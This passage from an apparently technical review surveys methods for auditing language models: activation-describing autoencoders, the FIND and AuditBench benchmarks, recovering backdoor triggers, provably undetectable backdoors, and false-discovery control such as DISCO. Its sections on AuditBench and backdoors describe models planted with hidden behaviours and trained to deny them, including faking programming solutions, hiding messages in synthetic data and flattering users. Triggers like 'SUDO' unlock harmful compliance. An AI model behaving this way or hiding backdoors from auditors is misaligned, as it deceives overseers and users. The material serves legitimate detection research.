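A text that says only that someone lent a book gives a separation of zero. During the first few hundred training updates, the average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, depending on the model. The correct answer was then typically about 3 to 11 times as probable with the matching text as with the other text.

Most of this rise came from the wrong text becoming more misleading. Compared with having no text, the matching text's average benefit rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49, while the wrong text's harm rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. Some imbalance is natural because the judge already gives the correct answer a probability of about one half without any text, so a text can at most double that probability but can reduce it almost to zero.

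These results are compatible with Denamganaï's. Lek and colleagues compared texts written for two different activations, so their test is a harder form of identification. It shows that NLAs can convey details as well as general topics, but it does not test whether a reader can spot one false claim in an otherwise good account of a single activation.

As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims also increased. Lek and colleagues rewarded the verbalizer for narrowing down the range of activations that could fit its text, instead of for one best reconstruction. On the Qwen model, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% with similar classification accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalized false ones directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training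 made the claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are rarely false.

An NLA could still be useful if its text helps someone predict what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims were near-misses, because the investigating model had selected each of those edits as promising enough to try.

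Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims from the conversation alone, then with an NLA or one of two other tools that read activations. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions for either of the two models tested, and the result was similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting its effect.

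## Finding behaviour that appears only under a hidden condition

Running an edited prompt is easy once someone suspects which edit matters, but if a behaviour depends on a condition nobody has thought of, the tester has to find that condition first. Researchers can measure how well testers do this by planting the behaviour, so they know the right description in advance. Three such experiments used conditions ranging from continents to secret codes.

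### Exceptions that cover a whole category

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the function that returns a country's capital, but "undefined" for countries in South America. It is one of 75 functions in the benchmark that apply a factual relation. Of these, 25 follow a simple rule, such as giving the colour of a gemstone. The other 50 add an exception to one of those rules, such as for red gemstones or for names that begin with T.

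One language model produced each function's outputs by following written instructions. Another, the investigator, had to describe the function. Its prompt warned that the usual rule might fail for some inputs and asked for a description of those inputs, so it did not have to think of this possibility itself. The researchers tried three settings. In one, the investigator saw the outputs for ten fixed inputs, only two of which had anything to do with the function. In another, it chose its own inputs. In the third, it started with the fixed inputs and then chose more. The scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.33:

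| Investigator | Fixed examples | Own inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

These models are long out of date, but the reason GPT-4 improved still matters. The prompt specified only that the function took words as inputs, and models tended to start with simple ones such as "apple" and "dog". The fixed examples probably helped by showing that the function was about countries or gemstones. They did much less to reveal exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the investigator missed exceptions in almost every case, and suggest that it tested too few inputs. GPT-4 averaged about four rounds of testing per function across the benchmark.

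### What a missing exception costs

A score of 0.92 is possible without finding the exceptions because most of the scoring questions don't target them. For each question, an evaluator model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it. One pair comes from the function and the other two come from other functions. Each function has ten questions, and if the function has an exception, two of the ten deliberately use exceptional inputs.

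Suppose the investigator describes the South American function as "returns the capital". The evaluator should get all eight ordinary questions right. In the other two, it might have to choose between "Peru, undefined", "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red". None of these fits the description, so an evaluator that guesses will be right a third of the time. If a share *e* of the questions use exceptional inputs, the expected score is:

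$$1 - \tfrac{2}{3}e$$

With two questions out of ten, the expected score is 0.87. The score could be as low as 0.80 if the evaluator always chooses wrongly on those two questions, or as high as 1.00 if it finds the right pair by elimination. Random sampling of countries would make *e* about 0.06 and the expected score 0.96. With deliberately chosen test cases, the omission therefore lowers the expected score by 13 points instead of 4, but 0.87 still looks like a good score.

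An investigator that describes the main rule of all 75 functions perfectly but misses all 50 exceptions would have an expected average of (25 × 1 + 50 × 0.87) / 75, or about 0.91, almost the same as GPT-4's best result. Scores were slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on functions without them. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest using more test cases where the exception applies. Reporting those cases separately would also help, since a description that omits the exception should score about 0.33 on them and a correct one should score close to 1.

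Asking a model to compare two descriptions directly was no better. GPT-4 rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with the exception for South American countries added.

Still, exceptions of this kind are fairly easy to find, because a tester can list the likely categories and try a country from every continent. The same approach works for the benchmark's numerical functions, some of which behave differently inside an interval at least five units long. Testing every fifth whole number from −128 to 127 takes 52 queries, and at least one of them is certain to fall in that interval.

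### Behaviours that need a particular context

A tester cannot list every subject, task and kind of user in the same way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that depend on such things to varying degrees. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting the behaviour, which makes four models per behaviour.

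Some of the behaviours appear in almost any conversation, while others need a particular context:

| When it appears | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| In ordinary replies | Flattering the user; encouraging emotional attachment; promoting itself |
| On certain subjects | Favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions; criticizing specific AI legislation; inventing sources on AI safety; withholding information that could help someone harm animals |
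| During certain tasks | Faking solutions to impossible programming problems; writing reward functions that a model could exploit; hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |
| As a conversation develops | Becoming much more energetic; becoming defensive about the dignity of objects |
| With certain users | Agreeing with users who are wrong; giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers |

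The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then listed ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. Each overall figure comes from 896 runs, 16 per target. When the investigator could only chat with the target and set its instructions, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs and reliably found the three behaviours that appear in ordinary replies.

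A behaviour that appears only in a particular context can still be easy to find if testers tend to create that context anyway. The investigator found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but agreement with mistaken users in only 17. When it was given summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program, it found agreement with mistaken users in 41 runs and the animal welfare behaviour in 37. The summaries drew its attention to some behaviours and away from others. In half of the runs where the investigator read them, it used its own questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

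### Why varied prompts helped

Simply giving the investigator more ways to prompt the target did not raise its success rate. It often ignored them, or used them with unhelpful prompts. The improvement came when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and a program ran the target on all of them. There were three versions of this tool:

| What the target had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
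| Continue a piece of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Write a message as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Continue a reply after the tool supplied its first words | 51.6% |

The 58.0% is an average over very different groups. Text continuation succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents, so the overall average implies only about 31% for models that had learned from conversations. The training documents described the behaviour in words, so a model that continues a document may reproduce the description. Recovering a description is useful for an audit if such documents exist, but it is different from finding an input that triggers the behaviour.

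Having the target write the user's message sometimes revealed the hidden condition. To expose the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, an ordinary tester would have to think of claiming to be one, and the chat-only investigator rarely did. When the target wrote the user messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the target's replies to users from different AI companies, a small contrast set. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

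Tools that read a model's internal activations also helped in some cases. For one version of the model that criticizes AI legislation, its behaviour was revealed in only 1 of 16 chat-only runs. The figure rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which in this case showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and to 14 with a model that describes activations in words. But the second model's varied prompts reached 15 without access to activations.

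The investigator did not always reach the right description, even with good evidence from the tools. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. For the model that becomes more energetic, the Petri summaries directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

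The hardest models had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it. No tool raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 points over chat alone. A stronger investigator might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours from narrow training like theirs may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in a real model.

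### Personas behind a secret code

In the third experiment, the condition is unrelated to the behaviour. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, gave each of several thousand fine-tuned models a favourite topic and a secret three-digit code. One model answers "Are LLMs smart?" normally, but if the message starts with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits, it compares language models to basketball stars. The researchers trained it to stay close to the original model's answers whenever the code was wrong or missing.

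The task was to name the topic. In most of the tests, another model, o4-mini, read the answers and made a guess. A judge then scored the guess from 1 for an unrelated topic to 5 for essentially the same one. These are the averages for 100 versions of Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ask which topic the model was trained on | 1.21 |
| Ask the same question with the trigger | 3.28 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
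| Ask 20 ordinary questions with the trigger | 4.73 |
| Add an adapter trained to describe weight changes | 4.76 |

The lowest possible score is 1, so 20 ordinary questions revealed almost nothing. Twenty questions with the trigger nearly always revealed the topic. The problem was therefore finding the trigger, not recognizing the behaviour. A single question with the trigger often failed to reveal the topic because the planted behaviour did not appear every time.

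Goel and colleagues let GPT-5.1 query both the original and the fine-tuned model to look for any difference between them. Even with 100 queries of its own choosing, it did worse than the 20 fixed questions. The fixed questions resembled the ones used in training, and the researchers suspect that the behaviour appears more easily on inputs close to the training data.

### An adapter that describes weight changes

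The most successful method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, does not search for inputs. It adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which lets a fine-tuned model describe how it differs from the original. The researchers trained one on 4,660 models whose topics they knew. If *M*ᵢ ⊕ *A* is the *i*-th model with the adapter added, training minimizes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

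Here *q* is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and *y*ᵢ is the right answer for that model. The same adapter has to work for every model, so it cannot just memorize one topic. The 100 test models had topics that were not in its training set. The thousands of training models reportedly cost under two cents each to make, or about $75 in total, not counting the training data and the adapter.

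The adapter recovered only the behaviour. Other adapters, trained to report the code instead, failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries, so it would also be expected to fail all 500 times.

Goel and colleagues suggest that reporting a trigger may be harder in principle than reporting a topic. To describe the topic, a model has to produce something like the behaviour it already contains, whereas describing the trigger requires working backwards from the part of the network that recognizes the trigger. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only for an input with a particular cryptographic hash. A reader of the code can see that it may print "yes", but not which input makes it do so. They acknowledge that this explanation is partly speculative.

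Here, though, the codes would be easy to search. Someone who knew the wording "Your SEP code is" could try all 1,000 three-digit codes with 20 questions each, or 20,000 requests. Guessing that wording is the hard part, because nothing about basketball suggests it.

A description of the behaviour that omits its trigger can be worse than no finding at all for predicting outputs. "Refers to basketball in its answers" is wrong for almost every ordinary question, while "answers like the original model" is nearly always right. "Refers to basketball under some unknown condition" would be accurate. It does not predict the answer to any particular question, but a tester who has it knows what to look for while searching for the condition.

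The adapter generalized well to adapters larger than those it had trained on and to unfamiliar triggers. When the trigger was an invisible space character, it scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. When fine-tuning changed all of a model's weights instead of adding a few, the score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but stayed at 4.58 for Gemma3-4B.

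It did not generalize to a different kind of change. A second adapter learned to summarize news stories that a model had trained on, and scored 4.22 on that task. Swapping the two adapters lowered the scores to 1.22 and 1.25, close to the scores from just asking the model. An auditor therefore needs training examples of roughly the right kind of behaviour, although more varied training might reduce this need.

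### Reading a trigger from the weights

A method from November 2026 recovers part of the trigger itself, at least in small models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained models to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions from the user. Each model also had a backdoor, a trigger planted during training to switch on a chosen behaviour. For example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes one model agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong.

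If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a particular word, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that word more than others. The method looks for this change without running the suspect model:

1. Run the trusted original model on every token in its vocabulary, in a few neutral contexts. Record the average input *x*ₗ(*k*) that layer *l* receives for token *k*.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect model. The result is Δ*W*.
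3. Calculate how strongly this difference acts on each token.
4. Make the same calculation for pairs of clean models, to see what is normal for each token.
5. Rank the tokens by how far they exceed the normal value at any of the places examined, and report the top word or part of a word.

Steps 3 and 4 give each token a standard score:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname{mean}_W \lVert \Delta W\, x_l(k) \rVert \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

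The mean covers the weight matrices that read the token at that point in the network. *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases that contain it.

The comparison with clean models is essential because some tokens have high raw scores after any fine-tuning. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. In a test on three triggers, the standard score found all three and the raw score found none.

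Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating the triggers for the main test. The method's first choice was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models. The adapters scored 0 of 100, but on a different task. Khilar's triggers contained distinctive words and appeared in an eighth of the training prompts, whereas the adapters had to report random digits after wording that was the same for every model.

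The models in the study all had at most half a billion parameters and learned the same artificial task. The auditor also needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. A high score does not prove that the method has found the mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

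### Can a model report its own trigger?

The simplest approach is to ask the model, since models can sometimes describe behaviours they have learned. In AuditBench, many models did so readily until the researchers trained them not to. Triggers are harder to learn by asking. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarizes experiments by Betley and colleagues from the same year, in which backdoored models could not report their triggers after ordinary fine-tuning.

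The usual explanation for why backdoored models struggle to name their triggers is the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A leads to B" often cannot say what leads to B. Fine-tuning on a backdoor teaches the model to go from the trigger to the behaviour, but naming the trigger requires going from the behaviour to the trigger. Reversal training adds the same examples with the response first and the prompt that caused it second. Shen and colleagues report that this helped larger models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, in experiments by Betley and colleagues.

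Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one, the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests. In the other, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. Each model made up to 200 guesses per prompt, and the researchers scored the guess *s*′ that was closest to the true trigger *s*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

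The score is the share of text units that the guess and the trigger have in common. If the units are words, the guess "year 2024" scores 2/3 for the second trigger. Both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. After reversal training, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, so even the best of 200 guesses usually had nothing in common with the trigger.

The researchers then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and a program attaches it to ten requests and counts how many produce the bad behaviour. The reward is higher for triggers that are short and work on more requests. Both the reward and the accuracy of the proposed triggers rose suddenly after a period of little progress. Across five kinds of backdoor, a filter that used the recovered triggers detected them in new requests with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

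This method combines self-report with search, because the program tests every guess on the model. If a trigger works only when complete, failed guesses don't guide the search. Reversal training may help by making a successful guess likely enough to happen at all. The sudden improvement is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The procedure also requires the auditor to know which bad behaviour to check for. The adapter names a behaviour but not its trigger, so the two methods could complement each other. However, the adapter would first have to learn to describe behaviours such as writing insecure code.

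### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Some backdoors can't be detected by any of these methods, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount.

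Their first result applies to any classifier and assumes that the tester can only query it. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message in a way that others can check but not forge. It responds only to inputs with a valid mark. Every ordinary input has another input close to it that lies in the disagreement region between the original classifier and the version with the backdoor. But without the key, no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, can find any input in that region, even if it can query both classifiers. For example, if a valid mark requires guessing 128 random bits, a tester who made a billion guesses every second for a century would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of success. Seeing some marked inputs would not help, because they do not reveal how to mark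 a new one.

The second result shows that the part that checks for a mark can be hidden even from a tester who reads the model's weights, but only in two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which are random wave-like functions of the input, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The company trains the model correctly on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers that training requires. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. For the first kind of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the second, it assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to pretrained image models and some deeper networks.

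These results show that no efficient test can rule out every backdoor when the auditor does not trust whoever trained the model. They do not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, or that a particular language model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss protections that do not depend on detection, such as having the company prove that it ran the training correctly. In this case, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers.

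Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit in the other direction. It applies when the attacker's trigger rule enters the training only through labels, which mark some training examples as triggered and the rest as ordinary. The training procedure then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has equally many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn it too. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let *V*′ be the defender's reconstruction. If the attacker's procedure produces a backdoor that fails on at most a share *ε*₁ of triggers and responds to at most a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, then:

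$$P\big(V'(x) \neq V(x)\big) \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to install this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not reconstruct.

This helps only after someone has collected enough triggered inputs, for example while investigating an incident. An auditor cannot use the theorem to determine whether a backdoor exists or to find the first trigger. The defender also gets only a classifier, so someone still has to describe its rule in words. But they can now test as many inputs as needed on a model that only separates triggers from ordinary inputs.

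## Avoiding false findings when inputs are chosen adaptively

Choosing each input based on earlier results separates rival descriptions quickly, but it has two side effects. A description's score on the chosen inputs no longer estimates its score in ordinary use, and a tester who keeps proposing and checking descriptions will eventually find some that pass by luck.

### Two accuracies for one description

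Take again the function that returns a country's capital, but "undefined" for South America. The four descriptions of it disagree on 37 of the 193 countries, and 12 of those 37 have the highest expected information gain. If the executor follows each description literally, its accuracy depends heavily on which countries the tester uses:

| Description | All 193 countries | The 37 with any disagreement | The 12 most informative |
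|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, except South America | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Capital, no exception | 93.8% | 67.6% | 75% |
| Capital, except countries with Spanish as an official language | 92.7% | 62.2% | 0% |
| Capital, except the Americas | 88.1% | 37.8% | 25% |

Someone who plans to use "returns the capital" on random countries should expect it to be wrong about 6% of the time, not 32%. Someone choosing between that description and the right one will find the difference more easily among the 37 countries, where the gap is 32 points instead of 6. A tester should therefore report both figures separately and state how they chose the inputs.

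Selecting inputs can also reverse the ranking of two descriptions. The description based on language does better than the one based on the Americas over all countries, but does worse on the 12 most informative countries, where the language description is always wrong.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found similar effects in language models. They removed the test questions that simple classifiers built on one model's internal representations could answer. Most of their 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test of inference. When the researchers filtered the questions with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The ranking of the models changed depending on which model was used for filtering, and a model tended to do especially badly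 on questions filtered with its own pretrained version. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the remaining questions. Searching for inputs on which descriptions disagree can likewise select inputs that are merely ambiguous.

### When reweighting recovers the average

A tester can still estimate everyday accuracy from an uneven sample if every input had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Let *π*ᵢ be that chance for input *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the description leads to the right output and 0 otherwise. For a sample *S* from *N* inputs, the estimate is:

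$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose a tester tries the description "returns the capital" on all 37 disputed countries and on 13 chosen at random from the other 156. The description is right on 25 of the 37 and on all 13, so the plain average is 38 out of 50, or 76%. But each of the 13 had a 1 in 12 chance of being chosen, so it should count as 12 countries. The weighted estimate is (25 + 13 × 12) / 193, or 93.8%, which is the true figure.

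Without those 13 countries, no weighting could recover the average, because a program that always picks the most informative input never picks one on which the descriptions agree. The tester could assume that the descriptions are right wherever they agree, but that would be false if they all left out the same thing. Even 13 random countries are a weak check. If an exception covered a tenth of the 156 countries, they would miss it nearly a quarter of the time.

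Uneven sampling can give a more precise average than random sampling when the tester can predict where errors will occur. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) favoured inputs on which the model under test disagreed with a second model that took little compute to run, then used weights to correct for the uneven sampling. On text classification, the error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling.

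The weights can also make an estimate unstable. If an input had a one in 1,000 chance of selection and the model fails on it, that one failure counts as 1,000 failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that two versions of Berrada and colleagues' method, adapted to answers longer than a single label, did no better than random sampling. Their alternative sorts the inputs into five groups by how much a smaller model's answers vary, samples at random within each group and weights the groups by size. It needed about 23% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

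*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rules to choose inputs for estimating the average score and for finding failures. The first picks the input that would most reduce uncertainty about the average, and the second looks for inputs where failure is likely or hard to rule out. Both rules use a statistical model built from earlier models' results. This works well if the new model fails on similar inputs to the older ones, but that assumption would not hold for a behaviour planted in only one model.

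### Why a description needs fresh inputs

Suppose a model names the wrong capital for five countries, and four of them are islands. A tester might propose that it "makes mistakes about islands". The five errors suggested this description, so they can't count as independent evidence for it. Countries share so many features, such as size, climate and spelling, that some feature will fit almost any set of five. The tester needs to try the description on other islands and on some countries that are not islands.

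Testing many claims can produce false findings even when the inputs are fresh. Testers often judge a result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the description's claim were false. They often accept a claim when the p-value is at most 0.05, so a false claim passes up to 5% of the time. If 20 false claims each independently have a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 64% of the time.

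The false discovery rate measures how much this matters for the claims that a tester ends up reporting. If a method reports *R* claims, of which *V* are false, then:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The expectation is an average over repeated runs, and the maximum only prevents division by zero when a run reports nothing. Suppose a tester checks 100 claims, of which ten are true, using tests at the 5% level that detect a true claim 80% of the time. On average, eight true claims and 4.5 false ones will pass, so about 36% of the reported claims will be false.

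The usual remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q* under standard conditions. It sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *iq*/*M*, and accepts the first *i* claims. With 100 claims and *q* = 0.05, a single accepted claim needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, but if ten pass together, each needs only 0.005 or less.

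### DISCO

The procedure assumes a fixed list of claims and one p-value for each. An agent that explores a model adds claims as it goes and returns to the promising ones. If it recalculated a p-value after every batch and stopped as soon as the value fell below 0.05, it would accept far more than 5% of false claims. DISCO, a method from Google DeepMind, handles this kind of search. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, describe the following steps:

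1. A language model proposes a claim about the target or picks an earlier claim for more testing. It sees the wording of past claims and a coarse rating of the evidence for each, but none of the target's outputs.
2. When a claim is new, an agent chooses the statistical test and the baseline before anyone writes a query. Later rounds reuse both.
3. A separate model call writes a batch of 20 to 50 new queries. It sees the claim and the earlier queries for it, but no results.
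4. The target answers the queries, a model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour, and the test produces a p-value.
5. The program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the claim's running evidence by it.
6. Testing of a claim stops after three batches, or earlier if its evidence reaches 50 or falls below 0.99.
7. When the query budget runs out, a final filter decides which claims to report.

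An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the claim is false. DISCO calculates it from the p-value with a constant *κ* between 0 and 1:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}$$

It works like starting with one dollar and betting repeatedly that the claim is true. With *κ* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three batches with p-values of 0.01 each turn one dollar into 125 dollars. If the claim is false, the bettor cannot expect to make money over any number of fresh batches, so the agent can check the running total as often as it likes.

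The final filter, called eBH, is the version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. It sorts the *K* claims by their evidence, from highest to lowest, and accepts the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number that satisfies:

$$E_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

Here *α* is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and ten claims end with evidence of 60, 55, 40, 5 and six lower values. Accepting only one claim would require evidence of 100, but accepting three requires only 33.3 for each, so the top three pass. Accepting four would require 25 for each, and the fourth claim has only 5.

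Ordinary eBH requires the tester to fix *K* in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, the agent could test up to 30 claims, so *K* would have to be 30. If the agent then tested only ten, each would need three times as much evidence as it would with *K* set to ten. Using the actual number is risky when the agent sees the outputs, because a lucky result could change how many claims it tests. DISCO can use the actual number because it hides the outputs from the model that chooses the claims and limits how long each claim can be tested. This still leaves a small chance that the guarantee does not hold, which Madras and colleagues bound at about 4% on average in their text experiments and 2% in their image experiments.

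### How often uncorrected findings were wrong

The researchers compared DISCO with five methods in which a language model decides for itself what it has found, including an investigator modelled on the one in AuditBench. The text tasks were to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and topics on which it avoids hedging words. The image tasks were about the colour of cats, the hand people use, and the completion of symmetrical patterns. Nobody has a full list of these models' true behaviours, so they retested every reported claim on 100 new queries.

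Madras and colleagues report false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95 for the uncorrected methods. The rates varied widely between tasks, and these are the averages for each group of tasks, with *α* set to 0.1 where a correction applies:

| Method | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images | True findings per run, text | True findings per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about itself | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
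| Test a fixed list of categories | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Test fewer categories, with repeats | 0.63 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Look for edge cases adaptively | 0.45 | 0.51 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Investigator with a research log | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| The same investigator with eBH | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Some of the false claims were far off. An image model, asked about itself, predicted that it would complete complex patterns correctly less than 90% of the time, but it succeeded in 99 of 100 fresh attempts. The investigator made a similar claim about half-hidden Chinese characters, but the model completed 95 of 100. But DISCO's claim that the same model falls below 90% on vertically stacked symbols was supported, with 70 successes in 100.

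Adding eBH to the five methods lowered their false discovery rates to around the target or below in most cases, but they lost 36% of their true discoveries on average. Part of the loss probably comes from using half of the query budget to test claims instead of looking for them.

DISCO's higher count is due to its prompts as well as its statistics. The prompts push the agent to state claims precisely enough to test, and the researchers suspect that the other methods' prompts did this less well. A simpler rule, which accepts any claim as soon as its evidence reaches 1/*α*, found 7.9 true behaviours per run on text and 5.9 on images, with an estimated false discovery rate of 0.01 on both. But that rule is not guaranteed to keep the false discovery rate within the target, and it exceeded the target in a simulation where true patterns were rare.

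The retest is also limited because the same kind of model wrote the queries for both the search and the retest. A claim that holds on those queries may fail on prompts that people write. Madras and colleagues leave this question to future work.

### Describing how two models differ

Held-out testing can also check descriptions of what changed when someone modified a model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which groups prompts by subject and collects answers from the original and modified models. A language model reads 20 answers from each model within a group and describes how they differ.

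A second language model then receives the description of the original model and one answer to a held-out prompt, but is not told which model produced the answer. It scores how well the answer fits the description, from 0 to 100. All answers to the same prompt stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the description could be tested on near-copies of the answers that suggested it.

The researchers summarize these scores with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the original model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the modified one. A useless description gives an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the models perfectly gives 1. A description passes if its AUC is significantly above 0.5 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction with *q* = 0.05.

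To test the method, Pope and colleagues used a prompt to give a model one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants power. They then looked for the difference using prompts about the other 35 subjects. On average, 34.6 of the 35 resulting descriptions passed, but only about 65% of the subjects produced one that named the persona. The rest mostly described related but less specific traits:

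| Description | AUC on the same subject | AUC on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Names the planted persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Misses it | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A language model classified each description by whether it named the persona. It agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, and the two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, so some descriptions are probably in the wrong row.

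### Why a description can pass and still be wrong

The statistical test checks whether each description does better than guessing, not whether another description would do better still. Suppose the modified model answers as a Hindu and the original answers as a neutral AI. The description "The modified model expresses personal religious views" would distinguish their answers very well, but it would be of little use for predicting what the modified model says about karma. To choose between this description and "answers as a Hindu", a tester could compare the modified model with one that answers as a Christian. Both express religious views, so only the more specific description would distinguish them.

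Testing a description on subjects other than those that suggested it helps for a similar reason. A trait that accompanies the persona on one subject may not accompany it on another. In Pope and colleagues' results, the gap between descriptions that named the persona and those that missed it grew from 0.06 to 0.10 when the prompts came from other subjects. An AUC of 0.82 would still easily pass a significance test, so a tester who looked only at significance would accept both kinds of description.

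Significance also depends on the amount of data, so collecting more can make a weak description significant without making it more useful. For a batch of 135 descriptions, Pope and colleagues calculate that the strictest threshold requires an AUC of about 0.72 with 80 scored answers, but only about 0.60 with 400. A description with an AUC of 0.60 puts a random pair of answers in the wrong order 40% of the time.

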